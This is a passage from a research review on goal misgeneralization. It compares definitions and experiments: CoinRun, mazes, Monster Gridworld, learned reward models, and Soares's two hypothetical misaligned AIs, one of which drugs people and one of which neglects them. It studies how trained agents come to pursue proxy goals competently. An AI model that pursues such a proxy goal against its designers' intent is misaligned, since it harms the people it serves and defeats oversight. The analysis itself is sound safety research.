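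For the misgeneralizing policy, the two logarithms differ by 15.9, so the odds are about 8 million to 1 in favor of an agent. For the capability failure, they differ by 3 in the other direction, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of a device and the probability of an agent is about 0.047. The published probability of 0.0674 requires a difference of about 2.6, which is possible if 72 and 69 are rounded.

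The definition sorts these cases correctly, but they were easy ones. A random walk of 50 steps, the length the researchers used, has a probability of 1/4⁵⁰, and −log of that is 69.3, almost exactly the device score for the capability failure. The devices therefore explained the failing policy about as well as random choice among four moves would have, and the test showed that the method can tell purposeful movement from near-random movement. The misgeneralizing policy is by design the same policy as in the first row, and it walks to the same square. Only the location of the reward is different. This fairly represents what the second view means by a competent failure, but it also means that we should expect a high score for agency.

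The result also depends on which goals are on the list. If the list included a reward for making exactly the moves the system makes, any policy could look like a perfect agent. Orseau and colleagues ran into a version of this problem, since one way of setting the priors might make everything look like an agent. They proposed reducing the prior weight of agents to compensate. The gridworld avoids the difficulty because every goal is a single square, but a video game has no obvious list of goals to start from.

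Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They computed the mixtures for the gridworld but not for CoinRun, where the case for a misgeneralized goal rests on watching what the agent does. Jacob Hilton, who commented on the 2021 post, had no doubt that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. Most people who see the videos would probably agree, but they would be relying on the informal judgment that the definition was supposed to make precise.

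### Training goals, test goals and quick tuning

*Goal Misgeneralization*, the 2022 paper cited under the first view for its remarks on classifiers, defines the phenomenon without a prior over goals, starting from capability. A system is capable of a task in some setting if it would do the task well there after a small amount of tuning, relative to what learning the task from scratch would take. The tuning might be brief further training or, for a language model, a better prompt.

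Goals have to meet a stricter condition. A system's behavior fits a goal if the system already does the corresponding task well, without further tuning. Its *training goals* are all the goals that fit its behavior in training, and its *test goals* are those that fit its behavior in the new conditions. The CoinRun agent's training goals include getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, but once the coin has moved, only reaching the end still fits. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if the intended goal no longer fits its behavior, another goal does, and the agent still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. If no goal fits its behavior, its capabilities have failed to generalize.

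Shah and colleagues apply the idea to Gopher, a large language model. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for first. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when an expression contained only numbers, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The ten examples fit both the goal of evaluating the expression and the goal of asking at least one question, but Gopher's later behaviour fits only the second. By the definition, Gopher presumably had the capability to answer directly, because a few examples without unknowns might have been enough to bring it out.

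The two definitions differ in scope. Langosco and colleagues restrict theirs to reinforcement learning. They argue that capabilities there roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. They consider the two hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Shah and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system, and their paper even describes image classifiers as pursuing goals. Whether the category has clear boundaries therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

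### Booking flights for Alice

The imaginary assistant that books flights for Alice shows how a system could learn a wrong goal without making any mistakes in training. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its features and chooses the flight with the highest score. Alice's weights for price, stops and night travel were [−1, −5, −3], but the assistant learned [1, −5, 2].

We can use the invented prices below to check that both sets of weights can explain the same choices. The calculation uses price in hundreds of dollars and counts night travel as 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight.

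| Flight | Price, stops, night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct night flight, $400 | 4, 0, 1 | −4 − 0 − 3 = −7 | 4 − 0 + 2 = 6 |
| Day flight with one stop, $300 | 3, 1, 0 | −3 − 5 − 0 = −8 | 3 − 5 + 0 = −2 |
| Direct day flight, $300 | 3, 0, 0 | −3 − 0 − 0 = −3 | 3 − 0 + 0 = 3 |

If the first two flights are the only options, as in the training examples, both sets of weights favor the direct night flight. Alice puts up with the price and the hour to avoid the stop, whereas the assistant counts both as advantages. When the third flight is added, Alice would take the direct day flight, but the assistant books the night flight again.

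More training examples of the same type wouldn't necessarily help. Let d be the extra cost of the direct night flight over the one-stop day flight, again in hundreds of dollars. With Alice's weights, the night flight leads by 2 − d points. With the learned weights, it leads by 7 + d. Both sets of weights therefore favor the night flight whenever d is between −7 and 2, that is, when it costs between $700 less and $200 more than the day flight. Even a million choices in that range would not correct the learned weights, but one choice between a day flight and a night flight, both direct and at the same price, would expose the error.

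Some differences between weights are harmless. If Alice's weights were [−2, −10, −6], every score would double, but she would still make the same choices everywhere. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behavior, distinguish this ambiguity from the kind that better-chosen situations could resolve. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can arise from the resolvable kind, when an agent doesn't meet the situations that would reveal the difference until after training.

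All this is also underspecification, as the first view holds, but the second view can also locate the error. The assistant compares flights correctly and books the one that scores highest, and only the weights that define a good flight are wrong. But a trained network rarely stores its preferences as three numbers, so for real systems the claim that the ability is intact and the goal is wrong needs experimental evidence.

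### Following the wrong leader

The agent that visited colored spheres provides some of that support. It followed the "anti-expert", the player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and kept losing points. But when its view was turned upside down, it just got stuck.

This comparison is better controlled than the gridworld one because it involves a single trained agent. The agent failed both tests, but for different reasons. With the view upside down, it could no longer follow anyone. With the anti-expert, it followed as well as before and lost reward by doing so, whereas an agent that stood still would have lost none. Checking only whether the agent still did its job doesn't separate the two failures. Neither does the table of decision rules in Geirhos and colleagues' account, because it sorts rules by the tests they pass, and "follow the other player" earned reward in training and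 failed under both changes.

At least one of these failures arose without being planted. The sphere experiment came out of earlier work on cultural transmission, in which one agent picks up behavior from another, and Shah and colleagues say they did not design it to produce a misgeneralized goal. Suau and colleagues observed that the designers of CoinRun, by contrast, had built the misleading correlation into the levels on purpose. The sphere example doesn't show how common such failures are.

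One could argue that the agent did lack an ability, even though it could observe its losses. Training was over, so the losses no longer changed its policy. To respond to them, the agent would have needed to learn beforehand that losing points is a sign of an unreliable leader, and it had little chance to learn this from an expert that never led it astray.

### A planner with a better model of the world

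*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the example of an agent that plans to show that the distinction between goals and capabilities makes a practical difference. The agent has a learned *transition model*, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It also has a learned *reward model*, p(r_t | s_t), which predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent generates several plans, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, scores the results with the reward model and carries out the plan with the highest score.

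If the transition model is poor, the agent plans badly, and improving the model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased towards the wrong outcome, a better transition model helps the agent make better plans for that outcome. Ngo and colleagues conclude that changes that usually improve generalization may be useless or even harmful when the goal is wrong.

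Imagine a CoinRun agent of this kind whose reward model gives high scores to the end of the level and none to the coin. With a poor transition model, it misjudges many jumps. Out of 100 levels with the coin moved, it dies in 40 and runs to the end in 60. A better transition model cuts the deaths to 5 and raises the runs to the end to 95. Capability failures have nearly disappeared, but competent runs to the wrong place have increased by more than half. The agent still gets the coin only when it happens to bump into it, so its average reward could remain low throughout, and someone tracking only reward might conclude that the better transition model had changed nothing.

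The argument is sound for agents built like this, such as PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues describe as using a transition model and a reward model to evaluate many possible sequences of actions. The actual CoinRun agent does not have these separate parts, so nobody can improve its model of the world while leaving its goal unchanged. Ngo and colleagues use planning agents as an aid to intuition, then extend the idea to any network that represents favored outcomes internally and selects actions by predicting whether they lead to those outcomes. They wrote that it was an open question how far existing networks without an explicit planner do this, but they expected it to become much more common. Their idea of a goal is more demanding than the one in either definition, both of which refer only to behavior.

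*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a sensible description of behavior but discusses planning agents in which one change reduces both failures. These agents plan by proposing targets and then evaluating them, and they sometimes overestimate their chances of reaching a target. Correcting these estimates requires a better grasp of what the agent can do, so it counts as a capability improvement. It also makes the agent less likely to favor a bad target, which reduces goal misgeneralization.

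This counterexample doesn't contradict Ngo and colleagues, who claimed only that a better model of the world *could* make matters worse. Their example involves an outcome that the agent can reach but nobody wants. The end of a CoinRun level is reachable, so a feasibility check would not rule it out. But the counterexample does show that choosing a target and knowing how to reach it can depend on the same knowledge, in which case "goal" and "capability" are not independent components.

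### Is it a natural category?

Langosco and colleagues go further than calling the distinction useful. They argue that goal misgeneralization is a "natural category" because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. In this respect they compare it to adversarial robustness failures, in which an attacker makes a model fail by altering its input. Whether the causes are distinct depends on what one compares them with.

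Langosco and colleagues argue that a goal can misgeneralize only if the training environment meets two conditions. It must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and it must contain a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new conditions. Without the variety, an agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail as soon as something changes, which is a capability failure. The CoinRun levels varied in everything the agent needed to learn to run and jump, but not in any way that would have let it learn the intended goal. More variety of the kind that teaches skills can therefore turn a capability failure into goal misgeneralization.

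The case for a separate kind of failure is much weaker when the comparison is with shortcut learning. A proxy that matches the intended goal only in training is a spurious correlation. Langosco and colleagues say that the two conditions are not sufficient, and whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias. They cite Geirhos and colleagues for the idea that models prefer proxies based on simpler features. The later theorem about the mouse and the cheese doesn't fill this gap, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize when goal misgeneralization is possible and do not model inductive bias. So far, inductive bias is the main explanation both for why a particular agent learns a particular wrong goal and for why a classifier relies on grass.

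Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments may be an exception. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

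That last habit is not very competent. But collecting keys was a necessary step towards the reward, whereas grass is only a background feature that accompanies cows. Keys also gave the agent something to pursue more often than chests did. Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures that care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A means can become an end only in a system that takes several steps to get what it is rewarded for. The cow classifier gives its answer in one step, so the standard examples of shortcut learning have no equivalent of the keys.

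## Third view: the terms describe different things and do not compete

On the third view, the terms can all apply to the CoinRun failure because they describe different parts of the same process, from the training data to the agent's later behavior. Supporters of the first two views instead argue over which term fits the failure.

| Term | What it describes | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The training data | The coin is always at the end of the level |
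| Underspecification | The training process | It could return an agent that heads for the coin or one that heads for the end, since both earn full reward |
| Shortcut | The rule the system learned | Go to the end |
| Causal confusion | The learner's mistaken model of causes | Reaching the end counts as the source of the reward |
| Goal misgeneralization | Behavior in new conditions | The agent crosses the level skillfully and runs past the coin |

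No single paper sets out all five rows, so the table is reconstructed from papers that each separate two or three of the terms. Langosco and colleagues, for example, treat underspecification as a condition for the failures in CoinRun and in their maze experiments. They argue that, under this condition, goal misgeneralization is unavoidable if the training method's inductive bias doesn't match the intended behavior. Chen and colleagues likewise treat causal confusion as a cause of wrong goals.

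Researchers who study shortcuts distinguish patterns in the data from what the model does with them. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a spurious correlation exists in the data, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on it. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, makes the same distinction and notes that a model may rely on only some of the spurious correlations available to it. Its method therefore first searches the data for suspicious correlations and then tests which of them the trained classifier uses. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) expresses the distinction in symbols, where u stands for the factors that matter to a robot's task and v for those that don't, such as the background. The training data can lead to a shortcut when u and v are not independent (p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v)). The robot has taken the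 shortcut when its actions depend on v as well as u.

Other papers fit the table less well. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes shortcut learning as a mistaken causal model, which merges two of the rows. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some define it by high accuracy on familiar data, some by a correlation that isn't causal, and others by how easily an attacker can exploit it. Even *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, which defines its terms separately, says the terms "describe the same fundamental issue".

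The rows are also less independent than they look. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the designers want as well as on the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses waterbird photographs, which mostly have water in the background. The background is a spurious feature if the task is to classify birds by appearance, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious. In the icy maze of Suau and colleagues, the agent's own habit produced the correlation, so the learned rule and the data shaped each other.

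### Same training, different agents

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows why it can still help to keep the terms separate. It follows up one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned the color of its target and not the shape. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow objects.

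Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment in a smaller maze, where training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, and most remained good at getting through the maze.

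The likely explanation is how computers store color. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a yellow gem there, but not a pure green line. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each. An agent's choice between the two lines also partly predicted whether it would prefer a yellow gem to a red line (R² = 0.56, so the first choice accounted for a little over half the variation in the second). They had expected a closer relationship, and some agents clearly did something else.

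Here underspecification is a fact about the training process, and revealing it took many runs. "Find the target through the red channel" is a rule that one agent learned. Going to the gem is what that agent does when the test offers a choice. Someone who examined a single agent could have described its rule and behavior correctly without knowing that another seed might have given a different result. Some results are also rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

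### When the training data separate the goals

The CoinRun training levels contained no evidence against the wrong goal, but agents in three other experiments received such evidence and still learned a wrong goal.

One example is the Monster Gridworld in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster that runs into the agent and is then used up. The best plan is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in attempts of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in attempts of 200 steps. In the longer attempts, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters.

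The training rewards did distinguish apples from shields, because the agent received points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this was enough to make goal misgeneralization possible. The agent trained on 25-step attempts collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step attempts, but it still collected some apples. An agent trained on 100-step attempts, which did encounter periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step attempts.

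Keys and Chests, the experiment in which the agent gathered more keys than it could use, is similar. An agent that collected keys and ignored chests would have earned nothing in training. Langosco and colleagues accordingly describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. When chests were plentiful, the main drawback of this strategy would have been some delay in opening them, which would have reduced the reward only slightly. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 50 steps late still counted for 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, of its full value.

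The third experiment used a maze with a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, which they enlarged in stages from size 1 to size 16. The larger the region, the better the agent did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

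This is less surprising given what the agent could have learned. Suppose the region is five squares by five. An agent that walked to the corner square and stayed there would miss the cheese in most training levels, so training would have penalized that rule heavily. But an agent that headed towards the corner and turned to the cheese once the cheese was close would succeed in every training level, and would fail only when the cheese was far from the corner.

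*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for something like this. Mini and colleagues took a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a five-by-five region and tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it.

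### Structural failures and underspecified ones

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might rely on the wrong feature. In a *structural failure*, a model that used only the right features could not get the best possible score on the training distribution. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that weren't visible in the photograph, so the ink carried extra information, and the most accurate model for those photographs had to use it. In an *underspecified failure*, a model that used only the right features would score just as well as one that relied on the wrong feature.

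Models trained in the same way should therefore share a structural defect, but underspecification may make them fail in different ways, like the agents that detected yellow through different channels.

None of the three experiments above shows a structural failure, because in each one the intended behavior would have earned at least as much reward in training as the learned behavior. An agent that always went for the cheese would have earned full reward, as would one that opened its chests without delay. An agent that switched to apples whenever the monsters were gone would have done at least as well as the one that preferred shields.

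But the experiments are not underspecified in the strict sense either, if that requires the right and wrong goals to perform equally well on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues' looser definition requires only that many models achieve similar, near-optimal performance. The data can then contain some evidence against the wrong goal, provided that ignoring it lowers performance very little. Whether Monster Gridworld meets this definition therefore depends much more on how many points the agent lost in 25 steps by preferring shields than on the fact that it was never rewarded for a shield.

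D'Amour and colleagues' contrast leaves out a third possibility. An agent might keep its proxy even though following it loses a lot of reward in training. Training would then not yet have found a good policy, and neither structure nor underspecification would be needed to explain why the agent kept the proxy.

### A formal definition of ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the strict version of the idea *goal-environment ambiguity*. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In one example, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. It might learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the two goals call for the same answers there, but they call for different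 answers when the system meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Let U be the utility function that training rewards, Ũ another utility function, and S the set of distributions used in training. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if they have the same optimal policies for every distribution in S. An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is optimal for U throughout training but, on some new distributions, is optimal for Ũ and scores very badly under U.

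Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ, and that on some distribution outside S every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. Suppose also that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally on S. Then it may return an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The reasoning is short:

1. Consider an agent that follows an optimal policy for Ũ in all conditions.
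2. On the training distributions, its policy is also optimal for U, because the two sets of optimal policies are the same.
3. The training method may return any agent that is optimal there, so it may return this one.
4. In the new conditions, this agent still optimizes Ũ and does very badly by U.

This is the closest the literature comes to a formal statement of the third view. Ambiguity is a property of the environment together with the training distributions, indifference is a property of the training method, and goal misgeneralization is a property of the resulting agent. The lemma shows only that the method *may* return such an agent. How likely this is depends on inductive bias, which the lemma doesn't cover.

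The definition is also too strict for the experiments in which training did provide some evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about the mouse and the cheese fits these experiments better, because it allows a small share of training levels to distinguish the two goals. In the remaining levels, it requires only that every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose the cheese lies on the only path to the corner. A mouse that takes the best route to the corner gets the cheese on the way, so the level gives it no reason to change its goal. A mouse that gets the cheese and stops has satisfied the true goal but not the proxy. The two goals therefore have different sets of optimal policies, and the level would not count as ambiguous under Friedl and colleagues' definition.

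The theorem as stated is about levels in which the proxy fails, while Monster Gridworld is more a case of small losses spread over many attempts. But the average loss is 1% whether a proxy loses 1% of the reward in every level or all of the reward in 1% of levels, and training that tolerates one loss will tolerate the other.

### Shortcut rewards and shortcut policies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions, not shortcut policies, which suggests another way to distinguish the terms. They make the point in a single sentence and cite Suau and colleagues on shortcut policies.

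A reward function can fit the behavior of the agent in the icy maze as well as that of the mouse, although the two seem clearly different. The mouse will find a new route to the corner in a new maze, while the agent merely uses its position to choose a goal. But if the agent were rewarded for reaching whichever goal lay at the end of its current path, its behavior would be sensible both before and after it slipped on the ice. As in the comparison of agents and devices, finding a reward function that fits proves little unless it describes the agent better than a rule about its responses does.

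The proposal faces a different difficulty when a system really does contain a learned reward function. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues first trained a network to predict reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and then trained a simulated robot on the predicted reward. The network assigns each trajectory a total reward r, and the assumed probability that trajectory B is preferred to trajectory A is

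P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The comparisons came from a known true reward, so the researchers could check the results against it. After training on more than 52,000 comparisons, the network predicted unseen ones very well. The robots still performed much worse than robots trained on the true reward.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
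|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot was supposed to bring the spoon as close as possible to the person's mouth. In most of the trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so the remaining distance was a positive number that shrank as the spoon moved. The network learned to reward making this number smaller, without treating zero as the best value. It therefore rewarded a negative number, with the spoon behind the person's head, even more than feeding. Under the learned reward, the resulting policy scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked as it should, and the fault was in the learned reward.

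Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the robot never received the true reward in training. Yet it should be an ideal example of goal misgeneralization if that term is about shortcut reward functions, since the shortcut is in an actual reward function that researchers can inspect. Chen and colleagues also describe "reward confusion" as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning. In one of their tasks, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. In trajectories where the agent goes straight to its destination and stops, still water is a sign of success. A reward network may then learn to reward still water, which the agent can achieve by stopping anywhere.

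Which name fits depends on what counts as the trained system. If it is the robot, the reward was faulty, because the robot did what its training reward encouraged. If it is the reward network, the case is very close to goal misgeneralization, because the network received correct feedback, performed well on familiar cases and gave high reward to the wrong outcome on new ones. Causal confusion can affect a model of an expert's actions or a model of the reward, so it doesn't belong only on the policy side of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' distinction.

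### Does the newest name cover two problems?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks "goal misgeneralization" itself needs dividing. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a 2023 post, he imagines two AI systems that both seem to make people happy in training by telling jokes and buying flowers. The first cares about something its designers would recognize as a version of happiness, but its version goes wrong in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in individual cells and fills them with opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other desires, such as for energy and memory, which happened to produce pleasant behavior in training. With more power, the balance changes, and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with people.

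Soares argues that these problems need different solutions. Designers of the system that hands out opiates would have to make its concept of happiness match theirs even in extreme cases. Designers of the system with mixed desires would first have to get it to care about one particular concept at all. Soares worries that people who confuse the problems will dismiss both by saying that a smarter AI would understand what humans mean by happiness. He agrees that it probably would, but understanding the concept doesn't make a system pursue it.

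He also finds the word "misgeneralization" misleading, especially for the system with mixed desires. In the comparison with evolution, he argues that the primates who invented condoms had never been pursuing the concept of genetic fitness, so they did not extend it wrongly to a new situation.

Several people disagreed in the comments. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that he uses "generalization" neutrally, to mean whatever a system does in situations other than the ones where it got feedback. He said the "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when a programmer says that software did the wrong thing. Another commenter thought "misgeneralization" still implied that there was one natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization", but conceded that people might take this to mean malicious generalization.

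A researcher on the CoinRun paper agreed that the two problems differ but denied that both are goal misgeneralization. In this researcher's view, a system rewarded for making people happy that does so with opiates still does well by its training reward, so the designers specified the wrong reward. Only the system with mixed desires would count as goal misgeneralization. This distinction depends on how the reward function would score a person on opiates, a case that never came up in training. The same researcher admitted that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution, although the paper's definition relies on doing so.

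Another defense of the term was a comparison to the classifier that detects snow instead of huskies. On this account, the goal is only something an observer attributes to the system to predict its behavior. This answers the complaint about primates, since an observer could have predicted much of their earlier behavior by assuming they were pursuing fitness, but not the complaint that the term covers two problems. An agent with one wrong goal and an agent with a mixture of goals may look the same to an observer until conditions change.

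The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is a small, real example of such a mixture. It went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. But Shah and colleagues chose examples in which each system would achieve a near-optimal score on some identifiable task in the new conditions, and this network doesn't achieve a near-optimal score on either "get the cheese" or "reach the corner". One could still call "get the cheese if it is close, otherwise go to the corner" a single goal. A commenter on Soares's post similarly argued that the difference between one clean goal and many fragments is a matter of degree and depends on the concepts used to describe them.

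## Can a wrong goal be told apart from a missing ability?

The second view depends on separating what a system can do from what it pursues, which Langosco and colleagues consider hard in supervised learning. They illustrate the difficulty with *adversarial examples*, pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Researchers disagree about whether the classifier malfunctions on such pictures or correctly detects a faint pattern that is correlated with the label. A malfunction would mean the classifier lacks an ability, whereas detecting a real pattern would mean it is competently doing something its designers didn't intend.

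The broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* covers any learner, and most shortcuts seem to qualify, because a little tuning could bring out the intended ability. A classifier that detects snow instead of wolves, for example, has probably learned enough about edges and textures that, with better-chosen pictures, it could quickly learn to tell wolves from huskies. The definition mainly excludes systems that lack the ingredients of the intended solution. Shah and colleagues give the example of the assistant that books flights for Alice. Changing its three weights could make it choose the most expensive flight, so it has that capability, but no weights could make it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

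Other papers sort the same failures differently. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcut learning as a failure of capability. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, lists "goal formation" as one of four capabilities, so an agent that settles on a simpler proxy counts as missing an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misgeneralization" to mean drawing "incorrect general lessons" from training data, with no condition about ability.

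Even in CoinRun, it is unclear whether the agent has a wrong goal or lacks an ability. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. If so, it lacks an ability that the intended goal requires. Their definition would still class the failure as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, unless quick tuning could get the agent to go for the coin.

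### One policy, many possible goals

Watching the agent for longer would not settle the matter. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a program meant to infer what a person wants by observing them. People don't always act in their own interest, so the program has to infer both a reward function R, which represents the person's wishes, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

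Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. The proof doesn't assume that the policy is a person's, and the table below applies the idea to the CoinRun agent.

| Assumed goal | Assumed planner | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the end | Skilled | Wrong goal |
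| Get the coin | Skilled, but takes the coin to be at the end wherever it really is | Missing ability |
| Stay away from the end | Always picks the worst move for its goal | Both |
| None | Makes the same moves whatever the reward | No goal |

All four pairs predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair wouldn't help, because absurd pairs like the last are among the simplest, containing little besides the policy itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the third row, also adds hardly any complexity. These arguments are only partly formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. More observations would help with Alice's flights, but not here, because the pairs agree in every situation. Choosing a pair requires an assumption about the planner that can't be derived from behavior alone.

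The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues adopted contains such an assumption. In their gridworld calculation, an agent takes the best move towards its goal except for random lapses. The calculation does not include a skilled planner with one systematic false belief, so it cannot arrive at the second row. The method comes from *Agents and Devices*, which takes what philosophers call the *intentional stance*. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains that, on this position, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals. Friedl and colleagues also assume the separation, because the misgeneralizing agent in their proof has a correct model of everything except the utility function.

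Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a stone in a maze with a piece of cheese. The stone can't move, so staying put is the best it can do, and a careless measure would count it as pursuing the cheese. They see some promise in a method by Everitt and colleagues, who estimate an agent's abilities on controlled tasks, then compare what it does with the best it could do given those abilities. The method suits systems that follow instructions, because a researcher can ask for each task. The CoinRun agent takes no instructions, so a researcher can't ask it to fetch a coin from the middle of a level.

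Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an easier check. They measured how well their agents did in levels where the true goal and the proxy call for the same behavior, and how much reward the agents would have earned for pursuing the proxy in levels where the two differ. The agents did well in the first kind of level and were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy in the second. This makes general incompetence an unlikely explanation, but it leaves open whether a mouse that runs to the corner can recognize cheese anywhere else.

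### The actor runs through the wall

Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's behavior and also two parts of its network that they had trained together. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses its estimates to measure whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. Both use the same image-processing layers.

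Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a map of the pixels that most affected the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

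Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In a typical attempt, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. An agent that acted on these estimates would have stopped there, or gone back after passing through. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall every time it got there (n = 114). They conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value the wall, which makes the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

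It is hard to say whether the actor or the critic holds the agent's goal. The critic seems the natural candidate, because Langosco and colleagues associate goals with understanding the reward, and the critic is the part that estimates it. In the planning agents that Ngo and colleagues describe, a part that scores outcomes also selects the plan. But the CoinRun critic selects nothing after training, so removing its final layers would not change how the agent plays. A definition based on behavior must therefore assign the goal to the actor, even though the actor only turns images into moves.

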